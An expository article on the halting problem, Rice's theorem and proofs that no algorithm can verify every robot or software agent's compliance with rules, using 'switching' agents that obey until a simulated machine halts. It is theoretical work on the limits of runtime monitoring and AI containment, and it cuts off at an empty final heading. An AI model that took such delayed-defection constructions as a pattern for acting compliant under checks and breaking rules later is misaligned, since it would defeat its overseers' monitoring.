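# The Halting Problem and the Limits of Verifying Agent Behaviour at Runtime

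## Programs, halting and reductions

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. The answer is obvious for some programs, but no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. This is a theorem, essentially proved about ninety years ago, so faster computers and cleverer programmers cannot get around it.

The halting problem matters outside mathematics because many questions about what a program will do are versions of it, such as whether a robot will ever leave its work area or whether a software agent will ever delete a protected file. Somebody may well find the answer for one particular machine, but computer scientists have used the halting problem to prove that no single method can find it for every machine. Their proofs need only a little theory.

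### What a program is

A theorem about what no program can do requires an exact definition of a program. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave the standard definition, based on a person calculating on squared paper who can keep only so much in mind and see only a few squares at a glance. The equivalent machine, now called a Turing machine, has a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or containing one symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next, possibly the same one. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and uses four states.

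The table is the machine's program. The tape is endless, so the machine never runs out of memory, although at any moment it has used only a finite stretch. No physical computer has an endless tape, which is one of the standard objections to applying the theory to real machines. The tape and its squares hardly matter to the theory, because any programming language that can express whatever a Turing machine can compute, given enough memory and time, would serve equally well. Nearly all ordinary programming languages have this ability, which computer scientists call universal computation.

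A table is also text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. Turing made this concrete by encoding each table as a whole number. The machine that alternates 0 and 1 becomes a 47-digit number. He then described one fixed machine, the universal machine, which starts with the description of any other machine on its tape and computes whatever that machine would have computed. A phone uses the same idea when it runs an installed app. What follows relies on the fact that a program can simulate another program step by step and can take its own text as input.

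### The halting problem and its proof

Let H be the set of all pairs (p, x) such that program p eventually halts on input x. A set is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given item belongs to the set. The halting problem is the question of whether H is decidable.

It is easy to tell whether many programs halt. A program whose only instruction is to do nothing halts at once, and a program that prints the same symbol in an endless loop never halts. Other cases are hard even though the code is short. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this search as an example because the conjecture is still open. A halting decider would settle the conjecture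 from a few lines of code, which is a reason to doubt that such a decider exists but does not prove that it can't.

The proof benefits from a strict definition of a decider. *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, lecture notes by the University of Strathclyde, states that a decider must output yes or no, never both, for every program and input, and that the output must be right. If a decider were allowed to give no answer in some cases, it could simply run the program and output yes if the program stops.

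Suppose, then, that somebody has written a decider D. Given p and x, it outputs yes if p halts on x and no if p does not. With D as a part, anyone can write the following program q, which takes the text of a program p as its input:

```
q(p):
    run D on the pair (p, p)
    if the output is yes: loop forever
    if the output is no:  stop
```

The program q only copies its input, calls D, and branches on the result. The Strathclyde proof assumes little more than these operations of a programming language, so it covers any realistic one. When q runs on its own text, its first line calls D on the pair (q, q).

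If D outputs yes, meaning that q halts on q, then q enters its endless loop and does not halt, so the output is wrong. If D outputs no, meaning that q does not halt on q, then q stops immediately, so the output is wrong again. If D gives no output on this pair, it fails the condition of always finishing. D was an arbitrary candidate, so H has no decider and is undecidable.

Adding a special case for q can fix D's answer on q, but the result is a different program, D′, and the same recipe produces a new program q′ on which D′ fails. For every candidate, the recipe produces an actual program on which that candidate fails.

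The theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides halting for every program and input. This does not mean, despite some careless retellings, that there is a program whose halting is unknowable. For any one program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct for that case, even if nobody knows which.

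Turing usually gets the credit for proving the halting problem undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper. Turing wanted machines that print the digits of a number without end. He proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, and from this he derived that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Stephen Kleene, a logician, published the modern statement with its self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis put the name "halting problem" into print in 1958. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, concludes that it is incorrect to credit Turing with the definition and the proof. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result.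 Their judgement seems better, because only a very short argument is needed to get from his result about printing a symbol to the undecidability of halting.

### Recognising without deciding

An algorithm can confirm that a program halts by running it and outputting yes if it stops. The algorithm eventually outputs yes for every program that halts. If the program runs forever, so does the algorithm, and no amount of waiting shows that the program will never halt. A set is recognisable (also called confirmable, semi-decidable or computably enumerable) if some algorithm eventually outputs yes for every member and never does so for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. H is therefore recognisable but not decidable.

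Some programs that never halt can be recognised by a cleverer method than waiting. Hamkins and Nenu point out that if a machine returns to exactly the same state, tape and position as before, it will repeat the same steps forever, and anyone keeping a record of the run will notice. This method misses programs that run forever without repeating themselves. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the search for a counterexample is one of these, since the numbers it handles keep growing.

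No algorithm recognises exactly the pairs (p, x) where p never halts on x. To prove this, suppose that such an algorithm N exists, and let R be the run-and-wait procedure. Given any pair, we can alternate between running one step of R and one step of N. Since p either halts on x or does not, exactly one of the two procedures eventually outputs yes, which shows whether p halts on x. This would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so N cannot exist.

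(The alternating trick works for any set. If a set and its complement are both recognisable, the set is decidable. The converse holds too, since a decider serves as a recogniser for both sides.)

Pérez-Acle proves that a set is recognisable exactly when every member, and no non-member, has some finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For a program that halts, the evidence can be the number of steps it takes, which a machine can check by running the program for that long. But any system of checkable evidence that covers every program that runs forever also covers some program that halts. Mathematical proofs can therefore establish that many particular programs run forever, but not all of them. If a machine can check the proofs in a fixed system of axioms, and the system never proves a falsehood about halting, then some programs run forever although the system cannot prove it.

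### Reductions and their direction

Once halting is known to be undecidable, we can prove that another question is undecidable without repeating the self-referential argument, by showing that an algorithm that decides the new question would also decide halting. Such proofs use a reduction, which is a computable translation of each case of one question into a case of another that preserves the answer. Formally, a reduction from A to B is a computable function f such that a belongs to A exactly when f(a) belongs to B.

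If B had a decider, A would have one too. It would translate each case of A into a case of B with the same answer, run B's decider on that case, and return the output. So if A is undecidable, B must be too. To prove B undecidable, one therefore shows how to turn an arbitrary case of the halting problem into a case of B.

The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards, and a reduction in the wrong direction does not show that a problem is hard. For example, for each whole number n, it is simple to write a program that halts if n is even and loops forever if n is odd. This reduces evenness to halting, so it shows that a halting decider could tell even numbers from odd ones, not that evenness is hard to decide.

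Here is a small example that runs the right way. Let B be the question whether a program ever prints the word "done". Given any program p and input x, write a new program r:

```
r:
    run p on x, with all of p's own printing switched off
    print "done"
```

The program r prints "done" exactly if p halts on x. If p halts, r reaches its second line, which prints the word. If p runs forever, r never reaches that line, and its first line suppresses any output from p. The translator builds r quickly by inserting p's text into a template, without running or analysing p. A decider for printing "done" could therefore be applied to r to determine whether p halts on x. This would work for every p and x and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such decider exists.

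The question of whether a program prints "done" can also be translated into a question about halting, by changing the program so that it stops when it prints "done" and loops wherever else it would have stopped. The two questions are therefore equally hard, and the modern theorem about halting follows easily from Turing's theorem about printing.

If A reduces to B and B is recognisable, then A is also recognisable, because we can translate any input for A into an input for B and run B's recogniser on it. The translation from p and x to r also reduces never halting to never printing "done", since r never prints "done" exactly when p never halts on x. Never halting is not recognisable, so never printing "done" is not recognisable either. Watching a program run can reveal that it prints "done", but no method can confirm the absence of "done" for every program that never prints it.

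If the program performs a forbidden act instead of printing the word, it becomes what may be called a switching program, which follows a rule while it simulates another computation and breaks the rule once that computation halts. Most of the impossibility proofs about agents use some version of this program. Rice's theorem, a general result from the 1950s, extends the same reasoning to every question about what programs do for which the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

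### Agents, monitors and two sorts of rule

An agent is a program that repeatedly senses, computes and acts. A robot vacuum cleaner reads its bump sensor, works out a direction and turns its wheels, many times a second. A language model that reads a web page, picks a next step and calls a tool is also an agent. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) models robots in this way and adds the condition that every round ends in finite time with some action, whatever the robot senses. Such a program is not meant to halt while it is switched on, so the interesting question is whether it will ever do a certain thing, much like the printing question.

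There are two places to look for an answer: the agent's code and its behaviour during a run. Somebody can read the code, or run an analysis tool over it, before the agent does anything. Runtime verification means checking a system against a rule by observing it as it runs. The program that observes the run and gives the verdicts is a monitor, and some monitors can also block an action. A lift can be checked in both ways. An engineer can study the drawings and calculate that the car will never fall too fast, and a governor on the cable can sense the speed and trip the brake if the car goes too fast. The governor works without a theory of the lift, but it checks only the journey in progress.

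In practice, people write a rule in a formal language, generate a monitor from it, and run the monitor on the trace, the record of what the system did (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, 2018). *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, reports that this method gives very precise information about one run but covers few of the possible runs. Model checking, the best-known alternative, examines every possible behaviour of a formal model of the system. Its guarantee is stronger, provided that such a model exists and matches the machine. An observer can use both the run and a description of the system. The one that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann imagine has the robot's program and watches the robot as it moves about.

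Rules come in two basic kinds, which traffic lights can illustrate. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) describes a crossing where the north–south and east–west lights must never be green at the same time. This is a safety property, a rule that something must never happen. If the lights break it, they do so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves the violation, whatever the lights do afterwards.

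A driver waiting at a red light depends on a different rule, that the light will eventually turn green. This is a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen. However long the driver has waited, the light could still change, so no finite part of the run shows a violation. Safety and liveness can also conflict. An issue of the newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A crossing with all its lights stuck on red is safe in this technical sense, but it is useless because no driver ever gets a green light.

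Whether a requirement is a safety property or a liveness property depends on its exact wording. "The light eventually turns green" is a liveness property, while "the light turns green within three minutes" is a safety property, because a violation can be shown with a stopwatch. Many ordinary requirements combine the two. If a bank wants its software agent to answer every customer and never reveal one customer's balance to another, the first demand is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Similarly, "the program never prints 'done'" is a safety property, and "the program eventually prints 'done'" is a liveness property.

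## An agent that changes its behaviour when a computation halts

The small program that prints "done" after running p on x needs only one change to become a program about conduct. Replace the printing with an act that some rule forbids, and put a Turing machine M in the place of p:

```
run M on its input, with no effect on the outside world
perform the forbidden act
```

The program reaches its second line only if M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M halts. Therefore, as with printing "done", no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever breaks the rule.

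Several papers on AI use this short form of a switching program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses it to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will be contained. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an agent that idles unless a simulated program halts. In Pérez-Acle's version, a program tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe once it succeeds.

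A robot can't run the short program as it stands, because each of its cycles of sensing, planning and acting has to end. If it ran M inside one cycle and M never halted, the robot would freeze. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann allow a cycle to contain only loops that always end, so whenever M never halts, the short program is not a valid robot program and a verifier of robots does not have to handle it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) later point out, in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, that robot programs, unlike those of classical theory, interact with their surroundings, may never finish, and always respond in finite time, so classical theorems about programs do not automatically cover them.

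The short program also does nothing visible while M runs. An idle agent obeys every prohibition but breaks most rules that require it to act. For the argument to cover those rules, the agent has to do its normal job properly while it simulates M in the background.

The robot in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's Theorem 1 avoids both problems by simulating M a little at a time and otherwise behaving like a robot that already follows the rule.

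### Two sets of actions for one robot

The construction starts from a robot with a program ρ that always obeys a rule P. The planning part of ρ consists of command blocks, one for each course of action the robot may need. In what the paper calls a structured program, each block does any calculations first and ends with an action section, and the acting part of the program carries out those actions faithfully. This layout lets a programmer change what the robot does without changing how it senses or calculates.

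Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner must never leave the kitchen. One of its command blocks makes it back off and turn when it bumps into something. Another makes it turn round when it reaches a strip of tape across the doorway. Each action also has an alternative. The alternative for a bump can be the same as the original, since backing off from a table leg breaks no rule. The alternative for the tape is to drive straight on.

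The paper calls a rule P non-trivial if some robot has a structured program ρ, together with alternatives for its action sections and a matching version of its acting part, that meets two conditions:

- With ρ, the robot's actions always keep P.
- If the alternatives replace the originals at the start of some cycle while the robot is running, the program remains valid and continues without interruption, but its actions no longer keep P in every situation. The situations in which they break P have a non-zero probability of occurring.

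A property is usually called non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The definition here is narrower, because the obedient robot and the disobedient one must also sense and calculate in the same way, and switching from one to the other must work in the middle of a run. Staying in the kitchen clearly meets this definition, and according to van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, so do acting legally and acting ethically.

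### The robot program, line by line

Every Turing machine has a number, as Turing showed. Let M_x be machine number x, started with the number x as its input. For each x, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann write a robot program called τ_x (the Greek letter tau). In plain pseudocode it looks like this:

```
start:
    b   := true
    des := the starting configuration of M_x
    c   := 100
    do whatever ρ does when it starts

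repeat for as long as the robot is on:

    sense:
        as in ρ

    plan:
        as in ρ, except that every command block ends with
            its usual action        if b is true
            its alternative action  if b is false

    act:
        if b is true:
            carry out the planned actions as ρ does
            des := the configuration of M_x after c more steps
                   (or fewer, if M_x halts first)
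            if des shows that M_x has halted: b := false
        if b was already false when this part began:
            carry out the planned actions in the alternative way
```

The flag b records whether the robot has seen M_x halt. It starts as true, and once it becomes false, no line of the program makes it true again.

The variable des holds a complete description of the simulated machine at one moment: its internal state, the symbols on its tape and the square it is scanning. The robot needs nothing else to resume the simulation, so it never has to start again or count the steps it has done.

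The constant c is the size of each portion of the simulation. Any other fixed positive number would work in place of 100. Each portion ends after at most 100 steps, whether or not M_x ever halts, so every cycle ends on time.

Sensing is the same as in ρ. Each planning block does the same calculations as in ρ, and the flag affects only the action at the end. The program contains both sets of actions from the start, so the robot doesn't rewrite its own code when it switches.

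The acting part does the robot's visible work first and then advances the simulation of M_x. M_x does not read the robot's sensors or move its motors, so its run depends only on x and is the same in a busy kitchen as in an empty one.

### Why the robot complies exactly when the machine never halts

Suppose M_x never halts. The flag starts as true, and the only line that can make it false requires des to show that M_x has halted, which never happens. So the robot plans and acts in every cycle as it would with ρ. Since ρ always keeps P, τ_x does too.

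Now suppose that M_x halts after s steps. The simulation advances by 100 steps a cycle, so the flag becomes false in cycle s/100, rounded up. From the next cycle, the robot uses the alternative actions. By the definition of a non-trivial rule, there is then a non-zero probability that a situation arises in which the robot breaks P, so the robot does not always keep P.

The word "always" covers every situation the robot could meet, not only those it does meet. A vacuum that has switched may never reach the doorway again and so stay in the kitchen until its battery dies. It still fails the test, because it would drive out if it reached the tape.

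Let K be the set of numbers x for which M_x halts. The two halves of the argument show that τ_x always keeps P if and only if x is not in K.

Suppose an algorithm V correctly determines, for any robot program, whether the robot always keeps P. Given a number x, we can write out τ_x and run V on it. If V outputs yes, M_x never halts, and if V outputs no, M_x halts. This procedure decides K, but K is undecidable, so V cannot exist. The proof about halting already shows that K is undecidable, because its program q calls the decider only on pairs of the form (p, p), and so the proof rules out even a decider limited to programs run on their own text.

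The theorem also allows the verifier to watch the robot for some definite period before answering. The proof still holds, because a computer can simulate the robot's program responding to a chosen series of sensor readings. V together with this simulation would still be an algorithm that decides K.

The same construction proves the stronger result that no verifier can confirm all the robots that always keep P and no others, even if it is allowed to run forever on some robots. This is because τ_x always keeps P exactly when M_x never halts, and the set of machines that never halt is not recognisable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that their 2022 proof extends in the same way.

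### A machine that halts at step 1,050, and some others

Suppose that M_x halts at step 1,050 and that the robot is the kitchen vacuum. Its first twelve cycles go as follows.

| Cycle | Flag when the robot acts | Actions in use | Steps of M_x simulated by the end | Flag at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | usual | 100 | true |
| 2 | true | usual | 200 | true |
| 3 to 9 | true | usual | 300 to 900 | true |
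| 10 | true | usual | 1,000 | true |
| 11 | true | usual | 1,050, halted | false |
| 12 | false | alternative | no further steps | false |

The simulated machine halts halfway through the portion for cycle 11, which sets the flag. The robot has already acted by then, so if it meets the tape in cycle 11, it still turns round. It uses the alternative actions from cycle 12. If it next reaches the doorway in cycle 400, it leaves the kitchen then.

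If M_x is instead Turing's first example, the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, the vacuum never leaves the kitchen. After a million cycles it has simulated 100 million steps and the flag is still true. Given the same sensor readings, its visible behaviour in the first eleven cycles is identical to that of the vacuum in the table.

A verifier could easily get this case right, because the four-state table makes it obvious that the machine never halts. The machine could instead search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The vacuum would then stay in the kitchen forever if and only if the conjecture is true, so nobody could say whether it always complies without settling the conjecture.

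Some simple machines take a very long time to halt. The construction also works for machines that start on a blank tape, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with five states that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps. A vacuum that simulated it at ten cycles a second would comply for about thirteen hours before tripping its flag in cycle 471,769. A six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36534 steps before it halts. A vacuum that simulated this machine would still count as not always compliant, although no vacuum would last long enough to change its behaviour.

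### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The proof requires unlimited memory for the variable des, because the stored configuration keeps growing if M_x keeps moving to new tape squares. Each cycle of a hundred steps can add at most a hundred squares, but the total has no limit. Each machine that halts uses only a finite amount of tape, but no fixed amount is enough for all of them. Kropitz's machine, for example, writes more than 10^18267 symbols, and a robot that stored them one by one would need far more memory than the atoms of the observable universe could provide.

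Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledge that their proof "depends crucially" on unbounded memory, which real robots don't have, even those with many terabytes. They suggest that the theorem still shows what kind of limits an observer may face. That is reasonable, but it describes a tendency and is not a theorem about any robot with a fixed memory. The proof also needs unlimited time, since a robot that will certainly be switched off after a year can simulate only a year's worth of steps.

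To build τ_x, a programmer must be able to combine ρ, the alternative actions, a simulator and an if-statement into one valid program that some robot can run. Most programming languages allow this. A controller that lets its owner choose only among ten preset routes does not, because there is nowhere to put the simulator, so the proof does not apply to verifiers for such controllers.

The 2022 paper by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen makes a weaker assumption, that a robot can be combined with an idle one so that its normal behaviour either starts or stops when a condition is met. The paper also allows the simulation to run on an outside computer that signals the robot when M_x has halted. This helps if the robot's own processor is too weak, but the outside computer must then have the unlimited memory.

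The last step of the proof runs V on τ_x for an arbitrary x, so it relies on V answering correctly for every robot. If V could decline to answer, or had to handle only one manufacturer's robots, it would not necessarily decide K. Restricting V to structured programs doesn't help, however, because τ_x is itself structured. The robots in the proof do not learn from experience, but a verifier for a wider class that includes learning robots would fail too, because it would still have to handle τ_x.

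The definition of a non-trivial rule comes in at both ends of the argument. It supplies the program ρ that keeps P while M_x runs, and it supplies the alternatives that can break P afterwards. Since M_x may halt at any time, a swap must be able to cause a violation however late it comes. A rule about only the first ten minutes of a robot's operation fails this requirement, because a switch in the second hour breaks nothing. Nor does the proof apply to a rule that no robot can keep, since there is then no ρ to start from. (Such a rule is easy to verify: the answer is no for every robot.)

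### What the construction does not require

The person who builds the robot does not need to know whether M_x halts. To translate x into τ_x, the builder only inserts x into a fixed template, as in the reduction from halting to printing "done". If the builder had to know whether M_x halts, the proof would fail, because the translation would already require a solution to the halting problem.

The proof requires only that a suitable ρ exists, not that anyone can prove ρ always complies. If ρ exists, so does a template that contains it, and that template together with V would decide K, even if nobody can say which template it is. The construction can therefore begin with a perfectly obedient robot even though it ends by showing that no algorithm can identify all such robots.

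The robot does not need to be intelligent. A vacuum cleaner would suffice if it had enough memory and its program included a simulator, which can be written in any ordinary programming language. The robot also does not deceive anyone, because the flag, the alternative actions and the line that sets the flag are all in the text that the verifier reads. It has no plan to misbehave later and no information about whether it will. The verifier's difficulty is in determining whether M_x halts, a mathematical question that would be just as hard without a robot. Theorem 1 is therefore not evidence that capable AI systems tend to behave well under observation and badly afterwards. Some may do so, but showing this would require studying those systems.

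The proof also needs no self-reference beyond what the halting problem already contains. The robot has a simulator and two sets of actions, but no copy of its own program or of the verifier. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann follow the standard proof in running machine x on the number x for convenience, but an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input would work as well. Their second theorem differs because its robot consults the verifier and does the opposite, and its proof doesn't use the halting problem.

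### An agent that complies only after the machine halts

The robots described so far begin by keeping a rule and may break it later. It is also possible to build the reverse switch, an agent that neglects a duty at first and starts to fulfil it only when M halts. Take a help-desk agent that must eventually answer every request, with no deadline:

```
repeat for as long as the agent is on:
    add any new requests to the end of the queue
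    if M has not yet halted:
        simulate 100 more steps of M and answer nobody
    otherwise:
        answer the request at the front of the queue, if there is one
```

If M halts, the queue at that moment is finite. The agent then works through the requests in order, so it eventually answers each one. If M never halts, the agent never answers any request. The agent therefore fulfils its duty exactly when M halts. It doesn't hang while M is running, since every cycle ends and it keeps accepting requests.

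The idea is familiar from classical theory. Barak's textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* uses it to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a program outputs 0 on every input. The proof constructs a program that first runs another machine and then outputs 0, so the program meets its specification only if the other machine halts.

The reverse switch gives a second proof that no algorithm can decide whether an agent complies, but it is mainly useful for showing that no method can reliably detect violations of some duties. The help-desk agent neglects its duty exactly when M never halts, and the set of machines that never halt is not recognisable. So no method can eventually expose every agent that neglects this duty without also accusing an agent that fulfils it. Prohibitions are easier to check because anyone who watches a run for long enough will see any violation in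 it.

The reverse switch doesn't work for prohibitions. A vacuum that wanders through the house until M halts and then stays in the kitchen has already broken the rule never to leave the kitchen. Staying there afterwards can't undo the violation, whereas a late answer still meets a requirement to answer if there is no deadline.

Compliance with the help-desk duty is not recognisable either, and the original switch is enough to prove it. An agent that answers requests until M halts and then stops answering fulfils its duty exactly when M never halts. Pérez-Acle proves the same result with a variation that needs no flag. On request number n, the program simulates M for n steps and answers only if M has not halted by then. If M halts at step 1,050, requests 0 to 1,049 get answers, and every request from 1,050 onwards gets none. Observing a thousand correct answers therefore does not establish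 whether the program will answer the rest.

When the duty is to answer every request, no method can confirm every case of compliance or every case of neglect. A duty to do something once, such as sending a report, is easier to check because watching the agent can confirm that it complied, though no method can confirm every case of neglect. The reverse holds for a prohibition, where watching can confirm a violation but no method can confirm every case of compliance.

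A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, as it does for the traffic light. If the help desk must answer within a minute, the agent that waits for M breaks the rule once the first request has gone unanswered for a minute, whatever M does later. But an agent can still answer promptly until M halts and then stop, so no procedure can confirm in advance every agent that will always comply. Deadlines are still useful in an agent's rules because neglect can then be observed while the agent runs.

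Pérez-Acle connects such duties with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Pérez-Acle considers the inaction clause the hardest to certify because it imposes a positive duty. That is right if the duty has no deadline, like the duty to answer every request. But harm usually happens at a definite time, and then the clause behaves like a prohibition. For example, if a robot stands by while somebody drowns, a recording up to the moment of death shows the violation.

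## Extending the proof to every rule about behaviour

The kitchen vacuum and the help-desk agent each had one rule to keep, but the argument hardly depends on which rule. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that covers nearly every question about what programs do. The theorem applies to ordinary programs, which take an input and may or may not finish. Extending it to agents required a separate proof and an extra condition on the rule.

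### Rice's theorem

Two ordinary programs behave alike if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever. A property is behavioural if any two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs the square of every input" and "outputs 0 on some input" are both behavioural. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

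The proof starts from the silent program, which runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. It either has the property or lacks it. Since the property is non-trivial, there is some program q on the other side. For any machine M, write the following program:

```
r(y):
    run M on its input, with no visible effect
    do whatever q does on input y
```

If M halts, r goes on to behave exactly like q. If M never halts, r never gets past its first line, so it behaves exactly like the silent program. Only one of q and the silent program has the property, so if an algorithm could decide the property, we could run it on r to find out whether M halts. No algorithm can find this out for every M, so no algorithm can decide the property.

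If the rule is that a program must square its input, the silent program breaks it, so q can be any program that squares its input. Then r squares its input if M halts and outputs nothing if M runs forever.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for programs that list sets of numbers, and concluded that no general method can extract any information about a set from a program that lists it. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Applications to AI need the same qualification. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They also argue that engineers can build provably aligned models from a finite set of provably aligned operations.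 That works only for rules that still hold when operations are combined, since two harmless operations can do harm together.

### Which side of a rule a machine can confirm

Pérez-Acle also concludes from r that the side of a rule containing the silent program is not recognisable, which is a stronger result than undecidability. The program r falls on that side exactly when M never halts, and never halting is not recognisable. This matches the results for the vacuum cleaner and the help desk, because the silent program satisfies every prohibition and violates every duty to answer.

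The other side may or may not be recognisable. Pérez-Acle proves that a side is recognisable exactly when a machine can list finite records of behaviour such that every program on that side, and no other program, produces at least one of them. "Opened the safe" is such a record, because nothing the program does later can cancel it. No finite record can show that a program answers every customer, because such a record covers only finitely many customers.

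Neither compliance with a confidentiality rule nor violation of it is recognisable. Suppose a program is given a secret, either 0 or 1, and must publish the same report in both cases. A program that publishes the secret once M halts complies exactly when M never halts, because both reports then stay blank. So compliance is not recognisable. Now take a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after M halts if the secret is 1. The reports match if M halts, but if M never halts, one reads 0 and the other stays blank, which reveals the secret. No method can confirm all such leaks, because a report that will stay blank forever looks the same as one that is late.

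### Why agents need their own theorem

Like the short switching program, r may never get past its first line, so an agent can't run it. Rice's theorem therefore does not directly cover agents.

This matters because some behavioural questions become decidable once every program is certain to halt. For example, we can find out whether such a program outputs 0 on input 5 by running it on 5. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, which are the functions computable by programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts.

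In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) worked out exactly which properties are decidable for this class and similar ones. A property is decidable if a fixed number of initial outputs settles it. Some less obvious properties are also decidable, but Hoyrup proved that any property a method can recognise by reading a program's code can also be recognised from the program's outputs and an upper limit on its size. This is possible because only finitely many programs fall within that limit, and the outputs gradually eliminate the ones that behave differently.

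Rice's paper contains a version of the theorem that still holds when every program must always answer. It concerns only the set of values a program eventually lists, regardless of order or repetition. A program waiting for M can therefore keep repeating its first value without adding to the set. An agent can stall in a similar way by doing nothing, provided that stalling cannot affect whether it follows the rule.

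Some recent work does not address this difficulty. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) treats being an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a non-trivial property of an agent's behaviour, and uses a Rice-style argument to conclude that no computable procedure can certify the property without either mistakes or omissions. But Majumdar's agents must stay within budgets for computation, memory and time, and a program that simulates an arbitrary M to the end may exceed any such budget. To support the conclusion, a proof would have to construct hard cases that stay within the budget.

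### Robots as endless streams of interactions

In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a robot reads a situation from its sensors in each cycle and produces an output. This pair is one interaction, and a run is an endless stream of interactions. The robot's behaviour is the set of all runs it can produce, given every sequence of situations it could meet. A rule is also a set of runs, and a robot keeps the rule if all its possible runs are in that set.

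A robot can output nil, which means it does nothing. An idle robot outputs nil in every cycle, whatever its sensors read. It can still simulate M internally, a few steps at a time, and detect when M halts. All idle robots behave identically, so either all of them obey a given rule about behaviour or none do.

The proof combines an idle robot with an ordinary one in one of two ways:

- **Delay.** The robot idles while it simulates M. If M halts, it starts the ordinary robot's program from the beginning.
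- **Cut-off.** The robot runs the ordinary program while it simulates M in the background. If M halts, it stops the ordinary program and idles forever.

The builder starts from a robot that breaks the rule if idle robots keep it, and from one that keeps the rule if idle robots break it. A non-trivial rule has at least one robot of each kind, so a suitable robot always exists.

| | Idle robots keep the rule | Idle robots break the rule |
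|---|---|---|
| Example | never leave the kitchen | answer every request |
| Ordinary robot to start from | one that breaks the rule | one that keeps the rule |
| Combination | delay | cut-off |
| If M never halts | idles forever and keeps the rule | works forever and keeps the rule |
| If M halts | starts work and breaks the rule | goes idle and breaks the rule |

In both columns, the new robot keeps the rule exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could determine which robots keep the rule would therefore solve the halting problem.

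The robot with the 100-step simulation needed two matching sets of actions that it could swap mid-run. Here the robot that keeps the rule and the one that breaks it can have completely different designs, because the proof uses only one of them and combines it with idling. But the rule must meet a condition that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regularity.

### What regularity requires

The last row of the table is correct only if the earlier part of a run cannot make up for what happens later. A rule is regular if it meets two requirements:

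- If a run breaks the rule, it still breaks it after any finite period of idling has been added at the front. The delayed robot needs this.
- If a run that consists entirely of idling breaks the rule, it still does so after any finite period of activity has been added at the front. The robot with the cut-off needs this.

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper states that an algorithm can decide which robots keep a regular rule only if the rule is trivial.

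The rule against leaving the kitchen is regular, because an agent that sits still and then drives out still breaks it. The rule that every request must be answered is also regular, because an agent that has answered earlier requests must still answer a later one.

A rule that a robot must not move during its first 100 cycles, so that people can step clear, is not regular. A run in which the robot moves in cycle 50 breaks the rule, but adding 100 idle cycles in front shifts the same movement to cycle 150, where the rule allows it. The rule is also decidable. The sensors have only finitely many possible readings and every cycle ends, so a verifier can simulate 100 cycles for every possible series of readings. This method always gives the right answer, but it is impractical because even a single on-off sensor has 2^100 possible series, or about 10^30.

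This proof needs the rule to be regular, but irregular rules can be undecidable too. "Send a report at least once" is irregular because a run that only idles breaks it, while a run that sends a report and then idles keeps it. A robot that idles until M halts and then sends its report keeps the rule exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide this rule.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider it easy to see that acting ethically and acting legally are regular. For legality this seems too quick, because many legal codes contain duties that can be fulfilled once and for all, such as registering a vehicle, and these make a code irregular for the same reason as the report. Their conclusion about legality probably still holds, because a legal code also contains lasting prohibitions, and the earlier robot with two sets of actions can start to violate one of those at any time.

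The proof also assumes that the situations in which the ordinary robot misbehaves can still arise after a delay. If the ordinary robot would misbehave only towards a visitor who comes on its first morning, the delayed version might still be idle when the visitor comes, and it would then keep the rule even if M halts. Starting from a robot that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance usually avoids this problem.

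### Why no method can confirm every compliant robot

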